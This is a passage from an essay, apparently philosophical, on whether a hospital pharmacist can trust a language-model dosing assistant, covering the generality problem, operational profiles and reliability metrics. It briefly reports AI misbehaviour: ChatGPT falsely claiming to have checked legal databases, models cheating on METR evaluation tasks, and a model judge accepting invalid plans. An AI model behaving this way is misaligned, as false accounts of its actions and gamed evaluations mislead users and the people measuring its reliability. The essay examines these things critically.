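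A trained skill, such as answering questions about doses, looks more like a faculty. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of games of Othello, a board game. The model became fairly good at suggesting legal moves. The researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, its moves changed. So training on sequences of symbols can produce something lasting and structured that explains the model's right answers.

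Magnus doubts that this carries over to chatbots, because their Othello moves will also reflect debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's play. Another difference is that a list of Othello moves fully determines the board position, while no collection of texts determines a future patient's kidney function.

The remaining candidate is the whole arrangement of model, prompt, retrieved documents and tools. The hospital uses this arrangement and can measure how often it is right. Greco's idea of integration suggests also testing whether the system drops an answer when the database contradicts it. If the system's answers don't depend on the documents it retrieves, the database is not part of any ability. Palermos notes that Greco takes no position on whether a person's cognitive character can extend to outside tools. If it can, a well-integrated system might count as part of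 the pharmacist's ability.

The arrangement seems the best candidate, but it is also the least stable, because someone can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon. The hospital can make it stable by keeping each part at a fixed version and testing again when one changes.

### One answer, many success rates

Even if the hospital has done this, it still has to decide which success rate applies to a particular answer. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used this difficulty, known as the generality problem, to argue against reliabilism in 1998. In an example Beddor adapts from theirs, Smith looks out of her window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near her house. The process that produced her belief can be correctly described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. Each description covers a different set of cases, which may have a different success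 rate. Reliabilists have to say which description determines whether her belief is justified.

An answer from a language model can be described in just as many ways. A pharmacist asks for the starting dose of a blood thinner for a patient with kidney disease, and the system answers 2.5 milligrams twice a day. The success rates below are invented.

| The answer as an output of... | Share of such answers that are right |
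|---|---|
| a language model | 70% |
| this model | 88% |
| this model on dosing | 81% |
| this model on dosing, with this prompt and database | 96% |

If the hospital requires a 95 percent success rate, the pharmacist may trust the answer under the last description but not under the others. Another description could include the patient's kidney disease, and the system may do worse on such patients. A description detailed enough to fit only this answer would give a success rate of either 100 percent or zero.

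Even if we require a faculty, someone still has to decide whether the relevant ability is answering questions, answering questions about doses, or answering questions about doses for patients with kidney disease. Kelp, who also thinks justified belief requires reliable abilities, holds that abilities essentially involve processes, so on his view the question of which ability is relevant is closely connected to the question of which process is relevant.

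### Replies to the generality problem

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a statistical way to choose the relevant type. His method starts with the cases in which the same kind of system solves the same kind of problem by the same procedure. It divides them by any factor that makes a right answer more or less likely, until no further division would change that likelihood. The relevant type is the broadest group that contains the case at hand and needs no more dividing.

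Suppose the hospital has tried the full arrangement on 1,000 dosing questions and it got 960 right. It got 80 of the 100 questions about patients with kidney disease right, and 880 of the other 900, or about 98 percent. Kidney disease affects accuracy, so Beebe's rule puts the pharmacist's answer in the group with a rate of 80 percent, and she should check it. The day of the week doesn't affect accuracy, so the rule leaves it out. A sensible pharmacist would likewise consider the kidney disease and ignore the day.

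It is hard to know when to stop dividing the cases. Suppose the system always gives the same reply to the same question. Dividing the questions into those it gets right and those it gets wrong then has the largest possible effect on its success rate. Every correct answer now comes from a perfectly reliable process and every wrong one from a perfectly unreliable process, so nobody could ever have a justified false belief. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that the statistical rule either gives no definite result or makes reliability equivalent to truth in this way.

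Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* defines the relevant type of process by the complete algorithm, meaning the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and the values of all the psychological variables that affect how it runs. A language model has something like these variables, such as the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Its algorithm is harder to identify. Engineers fully know the arithmetic that the computer performs, but that arithmetic is the same whether the model is working out a dose or writing a limerick. A learned procedure for working out doses would be specific enough, but nobody knows whether the model has one.

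Mark Heller argued in 1995 that it is a mistake to demand a single fixed rule, because the meaning of "reliable" depends on the context. A journalist asking whether language models are reliable about drugs may want the 70 percent figure. A manager deciding whether to buy the system for the whole hospital wants the 96 percent figure, and a pharmacist with this patient in front of her wants the 80 percent figure. Heller's view fits the way people talk and explains why none of the three is confused. Its weakness is that a salesman who tells the pharmacist the system is 96 percent reliable is also speaking from a context. She needs a reason to say that his figure is the wrong one for her decision, and the difference in their interests is not such a reason.

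Perhaps the way people ordinarily describe a process could settle how to classify it. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats part of the problem as an empirical question about how often people agree in their judgements of reliability. Conee and Feldman were pessimistic about this, and Olsson thinks work in cognitive psychology supports a more optimistic view. However, people have had far more practice classifying sight and memory than classifying software. If asked what produced the dose, many would probably say "AI" or name the product, so they might all agree on one of the least useful rows in the table.

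Michael Bishop replied in 2010 that every plausible theory of justification faces the generality problem. He argued that any such theory must allow that someone can be justified because she knows that her way of reaching a belief is highly reliable. The pharmacist who defends the dose by citing the trial is in this position. An internalist may value her ability to state her reason, but must also explain why the 96 percent figure supports her belief when the 80 percent figure is also true. Bishop's reply removes a reason for preferring reliabilism's rivals, but it doesn't settle which figure the pharmacist should use.

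A modified version of Beebe's rule seems good enough in practice. The pharmacist should use the narrowest group that she can recognise before she knows whether the answer is right, provided that the features defining it affect how often the system is right and the hospital has tested enough cases. She can see that the patient has kidney disease, but she can't see that the question is one the system gets right, so reliability doesn't collapse into truth. This rule makes the relevant rate depend on what she knows, which a strict externalist would dislike. She may also have to use a broader group if the hospital has tested too few cases in the narrower one. If only 12 of the 1,000 questions concerned children and the system got them all right, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent.

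### Which procedure counts

The procedural standard faces a parallel question. Suppose a qualified pharmacist spends two minutes checking System B's answer about the blood thinner, but may not have checked it against the current guidelines for kidney disease. Whether the answer came from "the approved procedure" depends on whether the hospital approved review by anyone, review by a qualified pharmacist, or review by a qualified pharmacist against those guidelines.

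A proceduralist can at first answer the generality problem by citing the rule, but the rule's wording also needs a justification. Suppose the rule requires "review by a qualified person", and the review met that requirement. If the rule's writers chose that wording because such reviews catch mistakes, they need to know how many mistakes reviews *of that kind* catch, which raises the generality problem again. If they chose it because patients are owed a human decision, they have to say how much attention a patient is owed, and accuracy alone won't settle that.

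Updates cause the same difficulty. A hospital committee approves a system after testing its third version, and the company then installs the fourth. The committee may never have said whether it was approving the product or only the version it tested.

### Describing the whole arrangement

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026), Brett Reynolds raises the generality problem for whole arrangements, which include a system's training, data filtering, human feedback, retrieval, tools, prompts and the institution around it. Each of these allows different descriptions of the process behind an answer. Reynolds suggests describing an arrangement by its "routes", the ways facts can shape or correct its output, such as records, measurements, calculations and expert reviews. An arrangement's profile lists which routes operate for a given task and which can check which others.

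The dose for a patient with kidney disease depends on the guideline and on how well her kidneys work today. The system can look up the guideline in a database, but it has no information about her current kidney function unless someone enters her latest blood test. A high score on questions that the guidelines can answer is therefore no reason to expect a right answer about her. The missing information would also explain why the system did worse on such patients in the invented trial.

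Reynolds proposes testing the idea with two sets of medical questions, one that records can answer and one that needs a current observation or measurement. Adding retrieval should help mainly with the first set, and adding a measuring tool mainly with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the distinction. He admits that a simpler theory, on which a system does better when it has more relevant information, could predict the same pattern, so his scheme must predict results for new combinations of routes and tasks better than that theory does. So far he has tried the comparison only on simulated data, and in one simulation noisy measurements made his scheme useless in practice.

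The proposal's main attraction is that someone has to fix the description before seeing the results, so a salesman could not choose whichever description made his product look best. No one will know whether routes are the right thing to describe until someone runs the experiment on real systems.

Reynolds also shows that a system's ability to use corrections can be short-lived. If a pharmacist corrects a mistake during a chat, the system may use the correction for the rest of the conversation. But if it keeps no memory between chats, the correction won't carry over to the next one or benefit other users. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a system's apology for a mistake as evidence that it learns from its mistakes.

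### Whether sensitivity to wording shows that an ability is missing

So far we have assumed that a model's right answers come from some ability, even if it is hard to say which. Critics doubt this when a small change in the wording of a question turns a right answer into a wrong one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Deflating Deflationism* as the "Robustness Strategy". A model with an ability should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough. The model fails on some of them, so the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that it exists. They compare the model to a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor may start to wonder whether the student has memorised the answers.

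Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such evidence can count against an ability, but they think critics are often too quick to conclude that the ability is missing. They distinguish competence, what a thinker can do, from performance, what she does on a given occasion. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so this failure is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

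People also make mistakes that depend on wording. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, though the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the *mother* had died. We don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason, so Grzankowski and colleagues think we should be careful about concluding from the riddle that models can't.

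Grzankowski and colleagues have two further objections. First, to show that a model has memorised its answers, a tester needs questions that differ enough from those in its training data, but it is unclear how different they have to be. Changing the names in a puzzle is probably too little. Second, it is unclear how finely to describe the ability. A failure on reworded questions might show that a model can't work out doses at all, or only that it can't do so when the question contains irrelevant details. They call this the specificity problem, and it is close to the generality problem.

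These replies are good answers to Grzankowski and colleagues' question of whether language models have mental states and capacities, but they help the pharmacist less. If a system gets 97 percent of questions right as the testers phrased them and 85 percent as her colleagues phrase them, the 85 percent matters to her, even if the system has an excellent hidden competence. Differences between runs, users and versions, which researchers have measured, matter to her in the same way. The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it looks, because psychologists have studied human mistakes for decades and institutions have had time to guard against them.

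The cause of a failure does matter to her. If a system fails only when it has to count letters, the hospital can give that job to an ordinary program and keep trusting the system with the rest. But if a new wording produced a wrong dose for unknown reasons, the hospital can't predict which other wordings will cause the same error.

### Instruments and experts

People would need grounds to trust even a stable ability. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the familiar grounds don't apply to deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models. He agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but claims that their justification must be of a new kind.

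Duede denies that a track record is enough to show that a model is reliable. The general record of deep learning doesn't help, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A particular model's record is better evidence, but models with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use. In many subjects, unusual events are also fairly common taken together, and a test will miss many of them. Since the models are opaque, scientists can rarely tell beforehand where one will fail. Testing on the hospital's own queries weakens this objection, though a random sample may still contain too few of the unusual ones.

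People also trust instruments they don't understand. Astronomers in the seventeenth century used telescopes without knowing how lenses magnified. Duede thinks they were justified because a physical process connected the image with the object, and that process worked the same way whenever the conditions were right. A deep learning model has no such direct connection with the world, because its output depends only on its input. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, but a language model without retrieval goes on giving the old recommended dose after a regulator changes it.

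Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that scientists designed. Duede thinks we can trust these because someone knows which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. Engineers know every step of a deep learning model's arithmetic, but not what general principles the model applies, if any.

Trust in experts works differently. A physicist may believe a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These facts suggest that good reasons for the theorem exist, but they count only because someone has examined the proof. Duede argues that even if a deep learning model has reasons, nobody can examine them. Some methods estimate how a model's output would change if the input were slightly different, but scientists don't assess one another's arguments that way. Many language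 models now write out reasons, which Duede's argument doesn't cover, but the written steps may not be what produced the answer.

Duede allows that opacity doesn't matter where people can verify an output independently. A pharmacist who looks up the dose in a reference book has grounds for believing it that don't depend on the model, though looking it up takes some of the time the system was supposed to save.

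### How readers judge a source

Most people who use a chatbot have no trial to consult, and Magnus asks how they should decide whether to believe its answers. He doubts that a single success rate would make sense, because chatbots differ from one another, companies change them without notice, and their answers depend on the topic and the wording. If a chatbot stops making a well-known mistake, it may have improved, or an engineer may have fixed only that answer. He then considers five methods that readers use to judge other sources.

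| Method | Why it often works | What goes wrong with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Some sources are well established | It has a model of how people talk, but not of the world |
| Style | People who write like physicists usually know some physics | It can write like an expert without knowing the subject |
| Plausibility | A sincere claim that sounds right may be worth believing | Guesses look the same as assertions, so the method can only rule out absurd claims |
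| Calibration | A source that is right about what the reader knows is probably right about a bit more | Accuracy on one topic is a poor guide to the next |
| Sampling | Different sources can confirm one another | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one |

Magnus illustrates calibration with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. ChatGPT 3.5 could produce a good account of inductive risk, a related and much-discussed subject, and then get the thesis badly wrong. One answer traced the thesis's name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The label itself shows that this is false, but other wrong answers were more plausible.

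Calibration normally works because a source's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. With a language model, that overlap may be more likely. Both the model and a pharmacist have probably met far more text about common drugs than about rare ones, so the questions she can check are likely to be easy for the model. She would learn more by looking up the answers to a few obscure questions and testing the model on those.

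The objection about authority has weakened since Magnus wrote. He describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. A system with a search tool can now retrieve a real case and link to it. A reader who opens the link can rely on the court's authority instead of the chatbot's. The objection about style still stands, because better prose gives readers even less help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

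Magnus admits that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can't be trusted. A single reader can use his five methods at her desk. Most readers can't test a fixed arrangement on hundreds of questions with known answers, but a hospital can. A patient at home and a pharmacist at a hospital that has run such a test might therefore read the same correct answer from the same model, and only the pharmacist would have good grounds for believing it.

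## How reliability is measured when behaviour varies

Testing a fixed version of its system doesn't give a hospital one success rate that holds for every user. Suppose the system gets 98 percent of routine drug questions right but 70 percent of unusual ones. A pharmacist in the transplant clinic, who asks mostly unusual questions, will get a much larger share of wrong answers than a pharmacist on a general ward, who asks mostly routine ones.

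Software engineers call the mix of tasks that a system meets in use, and how often each occurs, its operational profile. To find the system's reliability for one user, multiply each type's share of her questions (*f*) by the system's success rate on that type (*s*), and add the results:

reliability = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*s*ₖ

| User | Routine questions | Unusual questions | Reliability |
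|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.070 | 95.2% |
| Transplant clinic | 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294 | 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.490 | 78.4% |

If the hospital requires 95 percent reliability, the general ward may use the program but the transplant clinic may not, even though it is the same program. It would score 84 percent on a test with equal numbers of routine and unusual questions, which misstates its reliability in both places.

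These averages help each department decide whether to adopt the system but are less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular answer. If the pharmacist on the general ward can see that a question is unusual, she should use the 70 percent figure. This is another instance of the generality problem.

### The case for user-specific reliability

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that every claim about a language model's reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) shows how a model did on those questions, but a reliability claim is about how likely the model is to fail in future use. To infer reliability from a benchmark score, a tester has to show that the questions resemble the user's own or correct for the difference.

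Sometimes the correction is easy. A hospital could test 500 routine and 500 unusual questions, to learn more about the unusual ones, and then weight the two success rates by how often each department gets each kind. But weighting can't make up for missing questions. If the test included nothing about children, no calculation would show how the system does on those questions.

Zhao also distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to estimate how often failures will happen. Testers who look for faults choose hard or suspicious cases, so their results may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Fixing many faults may not make a system much more reliable. In a 1984 study of nine IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing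 a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A long list of corrected faults is therefore weak evidence that a system has become more reliable, even if its developers followed an approved procedure for finding them.

Users also differ in how they put the same question. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Zhao, found that changing a question's format without changing its meaning could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. That maximum doesn't show how often real users would choose the bad formats. Suppose our system gets 99 percent of questions right when the drug names are written out and 90 percent when they are abbreviated. If testers always write the names out but pharmacists abbreviate them 60 percent of the time, the testers will measure 99 percent accuracy, while the pharmacists will get right answers 93.6 percent of the time.

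A reliability claim also needs a margin for chance. In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a customer-support system only if it can be 95 percent confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations. The company estimates a rate of 1.8 percent from its tests, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 percent, so it should not accept the system yet. The true rate may well be below 2.5 percent, but the company hasn't run enough tests to show it.

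Zhao offers a research programme but no new data, and he says that nobody has yet validated the whole approach. The hardest part may be determining the profile. A hospital can count the questions its staff ask, but privacy rules may limit what it can keep, and dangerous questions may be too rare to count well. The hospital also has to guess what staff will ask before it buys a system. They might move from routine questions to harder ones as they come to trust it.

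### From a success rate to a forecast

A success rate doesn't directly show how long a system is likely to go without a mistake. If each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the pharmacist on the general ward has a 37 percent chance of getting 20 right answers in a row (0.952^20), and the one in the transplant clinic has less than a 1 percent chance.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing, when the tasks come from a given operational profile. The ordinary success rate is the special case of one task. The paper calls its method of estimating this probability HIP-LLM.

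Like the calculation that Littlewood and Strigini prefer, HIP-LLM uses test results to update an assessor's earlier beliefs. In the simplest version, those beliefs work like a few imaginary results. If she begins with one imaginary success and one failure, and then sees 48 right answers out of 50, she should give the next answer a 49/52 chance of being right, or about 94 percent. The chance that the next ten will all be right is 58 percent.

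A more sceptical assessor might start with one imaginary success and three imaginary failures, and would put the chance that the next answer is right at 49/54, or about 91 percent. HIP-LLM takes a range of starting views and produces a range of estimates, which usually narrows as evidence comes in. After 480 right answers out of 500, the two assessors' estimates would be 95.8 and 95.4 percent.

The method also groups related tasks. Results on one kind of programming problem count as some evidence about another kind, but not about reading comprehension. This helps when there are few tests of one kind, because the assessor can also use results from related tasks. However, the estimate can be misleading if the tasks are less alike than the assessor supposed. For example, if a hospital grouped 300 test questions about adults with 12 about children, good results for adults would raise its estimate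 for children.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models, using two sets of programming problems and two of reading comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of the questions correctly in one reading set and 55.2 percent in the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 percent. If 10 percent of a user's questions resemble the second set and the rest resemble the first, these scores imply a reliability of about 87 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for Sonnet. If 90 percent resemble the second set, the figures are about 59 and 85 percent. GPT-4o is slightly better for someone whose questions all resemble the first set.

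Some of the paper's other numbers are doubtful. Its accuracy table and task mix imply that GPT-4o would get about 68 percent of all tasks right, but the text gives at least 80 percent for every model. In a simulation with a known reliability, a much simpler method did about as well as HIP-LLM on small samples. On large samples, two of HIP-LLM's median estimates fall outside its own 90 percent intervals, which should be impossible. The definition and the effect of the task mix don't depend on these results, but a hospital would want the method checked before using it.

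### The assumption that tasks are independent

HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend this assumption for users who open a new chat for every task. They count a series of related prompts as one task, and in their main experiments they cleared the model's context between tasks. They accept that the assumption fails for long conversations and for systems that carry information from one task to another.

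A pharmacist who asks 20 questions in one chat may break the assumption that answers are independent. If the system mistakes the patient's weight in its second answer, it may get every later dose wrong. Suppose a hospital collects 2,000 answers from 100 conversations of 20 answers each, and the correlation between answers in the same conversation is 0.3. By the standard correction, these give only about as much information as 300 independent answers (2,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.3). If the hospital treated all 2,000 as independent, it would be far too confident in its estimate. It could avoid the problem by counting each conversation as one task, but it would then have only 100 results.

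### Being right and being consistent

A system's 80 percent success rate on a type of question can arise in different ways. The system might have an 80 percent chance of getting each question right every time it is asked, or it might always get the same 80 percent of questions right and always get the rest wrong.

| Five runs on one randomly chosen question | Errors independent between runs | Errors depend only on the question |
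|---|---|---|
| First run right | 80% | 80% |
| All five right | 33% | 80% |
| At least one right | 99.97% | 80% |
| Most of the five right | 94% | 80% |

A user who asks once has the same chance of a right answer from either system, so a simple reliabilist standard rates them equally. They differ in what she can do about the errors. She can ask the first system five times and take the majority answer. Asking the second system again is useless, but if she can learn which questions it gets wrong, she can send those to a colleague.

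If a system's errors depend only on the question, running 100 questions five times each gives no more information about how it will do on other questions than running them once. A company that advertises "500 test runs" may have tested the system on only 100 questions.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI agents behave. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web or issuing a refund, as well as answering questions. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, the paper divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The table shows its main measures, all scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

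| Dimension | What they measure | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | The average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs use similar amounts of time and money | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Accuracy after the change ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
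| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy (calibration) | 1 − the average gap between the two, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Whether confidence is high on successes and low on failures (the Brier score) | 1 − the average of (confidence − result)², where a success is 1 and a failure 0 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

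Some reliability measures also compare which actions an agent takes, and in what order, from run to run. Another measure, discrimination, is how well the agent's confidence ranks successes above failures. It is calculated as an AUC, the same statistic Wu and Zhang reported for their face classifier. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time and always says it is 70 percent confident is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is no better than chance because its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

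Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

With many runs per task, the first measure of consistency would give 0.36 to the system whose errors are independent and 1 to the one whose errors depend only on the question. But with only five runs, it overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

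### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require things like searching the web, doing calculations and reading files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and pay refunds. They ran each task five times, had another model reword the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

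Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Every model often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on another, even though the researchers had removed deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

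Faulty tools and changed formats had little effect on most models, but rewording the instructions still lowered the performance of several, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in use, so these results don't show that the models are robust to technical changes in general. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies what should stay stable, under which changes, over what range, and how much variation is tolerable. They give the example of a program that detected diabetic eye disease as well as certified specialists did, but couldn't grade many of the images taken in clinics in Thailand because of poor lighting.

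Newer models were better calibrated, but this did not always help users find errors. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models a user who kept only the most confident answers would have done no better than by choosing at random. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

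The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 80 percent and its errors depend mainly on the task, its measured score will typically be off by about 8 points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The study also used a single software set-up for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave accuracy out of their reliability score, which is a more basic limit. Imagine an agent that always completes the same 10 tasks out of 100, however they are worded, and always knows which 10. Its score would be close to perfect, but a reliabilist would call it unreliable because it fails 90 percent of the time. So the finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy means that a user often can't tell beforehand which runs will fail, but it is not evidence that accuracy has failed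 to improve.

Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that the older engineering definition can be applied to agents yet. That definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known operational profile and a fixed set of conditions. But an agent may face any web page or request, and it may reach the right result in an unsafe way. Zhao thinks the old definition still holds and that only the modelling has become harder. Each position seems reasonable for some systems. A hospital can spend three months recording what its pharmacists ask and get a usable profile. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't do this for every future customer, but it could publish success rates by type of task and let customers apply their own weights.

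### How long an estimate lasts

A reliability estimate applies only to the version tested. For Zhao, the version includes the whole system around the model, including the filters and the rules for choosing which model answers a request. He cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions released only months apart. Anyone making a claim about reliability should therefore name the version and specify which changes would require a new test.

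An update can change which queries a system gets wrong without changing its success rate. Suppose the pharmacy repeats its trial of 1,000 queries on a new version of System A and again gets 970 right answers. The update might have corrected 25 of the old 30 errors and introduced 25 new ones. A pharmacist who had learned where A usually goes wrong would then no longer know which answers to check. The pharmacy can detect this by comparing the two versions' answers to each query.

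If a system changes gradually, its users can give old results less weight. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recommends methods of this kind, which engineers already use for sensors and other imperfect components. If the hospital checks 100 answers a month and reduces the weight of all earlier results by a tenth each month, its record will never count for more than 1,000 answers, however long it continues. By the 3/*n* rule, even an error-free record could not rule out a failure rate of 2 in 1,000.

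Gradual discounting is also slow to detect a sudden drop. If an update reduced the success rate from 97 to 85 percent, the hospital's estimate a month later would still be about 96 percent. When a company announces an update, it is safer to start a new record and treat the old one only as a rough guide.

A reliability estimate can also become outdated when a system stays the same but its users or surroundings change. In another of Freiesleben and Grote's examples, a program that predicted which borrowers would default treated different social groups fairly at first. Within a few months, better-off applicants had learned how to get good scores, and the program was charging disadvantaged groups higher interest. Repeating the test on the original applicants' data would not have detected this.

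### Decisions that come before the score

All these calculations require someone to decide which runs count as successes and which as failures. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

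The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in 45, cheating in 15 and failing in 40. Its success rate is 45 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 53 percent if testers discard those runs. Only the first figure is below one half, so the time horizon would be longer than these tasks under the other two rules. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, the horizon could be much longer.

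The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems for comparing models, with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked out problems with high failure rates, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, many apparent failures may have been correct programs.

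Cuadron and colleagues found similar problems in the airline part of τ-bench, where 24 of the 50 tasks had errors such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and found that accuracy was markedly higher on these than on the full set. Calibration was also better, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

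A language model acting as judge can distort a score even more. Samani and Atkeson describe a study by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and also judged whether plans were valid. An independent program found 55 of 100 plans valid. GPT-4 accepted 54 of those 55, but also 38 of the 45 invalid plans. If the researchers had relied on GPT-4's judgments, they would have reported a success rate of 92 percent instead of 55.

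In the same study, the score depended heavily on which system was tested. GPT-4 alone produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems on its first attempts. When the independent program pointed out mistakes and GPT-4 tried again, the total reached 88. The second figure measures GPT-4 together with the checking program, so it overstates how reliable the model would be for a hospital that bought it alone.

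Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues scored one set of programming problems twice, once counting only the model's first solution and once counting a problem as solved if any of three solutions passed. The second rule gave a higher estimate, though the two ranges overlapped considerably. That rule suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep the solution that works. It is less suitable for a pharmacist given three different doses, because she usually can't tell which one is right.

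### What this concedes to the procedural standard

A reliabilist has to concede that measuring reliability requires a procedure, and that a careless procedure can make the result worthless. She also has good reason to want testers to set the rules before they see the results, because a company that could choose afterwards between 11.3 hours and 270 hours could defend almost any claim about its model. Likewise, System A's 970 right answers out of 1,000 support the pharmacist's trust only if the pharmacy used realistic queries, had the correct answers, and did not quietly drop the queries that A got wrong.

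However, these requirements apply to the testers and don't settle whether A must show its reasoning or whether its makers must have followed an approved development method. A proceduralist who insists only on sound testing before anyone relies on a system asks for something a careful reliabilist already wants.

The SWE-bench audit also counts against treating test procedures as authoritative in themselves. Someone who ran the official tests correctly would have marked correct programs as wrong. The auditors could identify the flaws because they could check the tests against a separate standard, whether a program did what the problem required. A proceduralist can reply that she considers approved steps necessary but not sufficient. But passing the flawed tests was also an approved step, and a program that failed them could still be good to use.

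Some decisions about how to measure reliability depend on values, and better measurement won't settle them. In their safety score, Rabanser and colleagues count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. Someone else might think that one serious violation is as bad as a hundred minor ones. Whether "I don't know" counts as a failure also depends on the user. If a system answers 90 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 6, its failure rate is 4 percent for a pharmacist who can look up the declined questions and 10 percent for a night nurse who can't. Once someone has specified what counts as a failure, how often the system fails is a matter of fact. A hospital could publish a separate rate for each group instead of imposing one definition on everybody.

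## Whether checking the reasoning adds to checking the answer

A success rate measures how often a system's answers are right, however it reached them. But many systems now write out their steps, so a user can check those too. Suppose a patient weighs 60 kilograms and needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. A system writes that 5 × 60 is 250, adds 50 "for safety", and answers 300 milligrams. The dose is right only because two mistakes cancelled out, but a test that scores only final answers would count it as a success. A user who read the steps would see both mistakes and have good reason not to trust the system with the next patient.

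### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Developers can also use either kind of check to train a model. In *outcome supervision*, they give the model feedback only on whether its final answer was right. In *process supervision*, they give it feedback on each step of its reasoning. Outcome supervision takes less human work, because a program can compare a numerical answer with an answer key, while a person usually has to read the steps.

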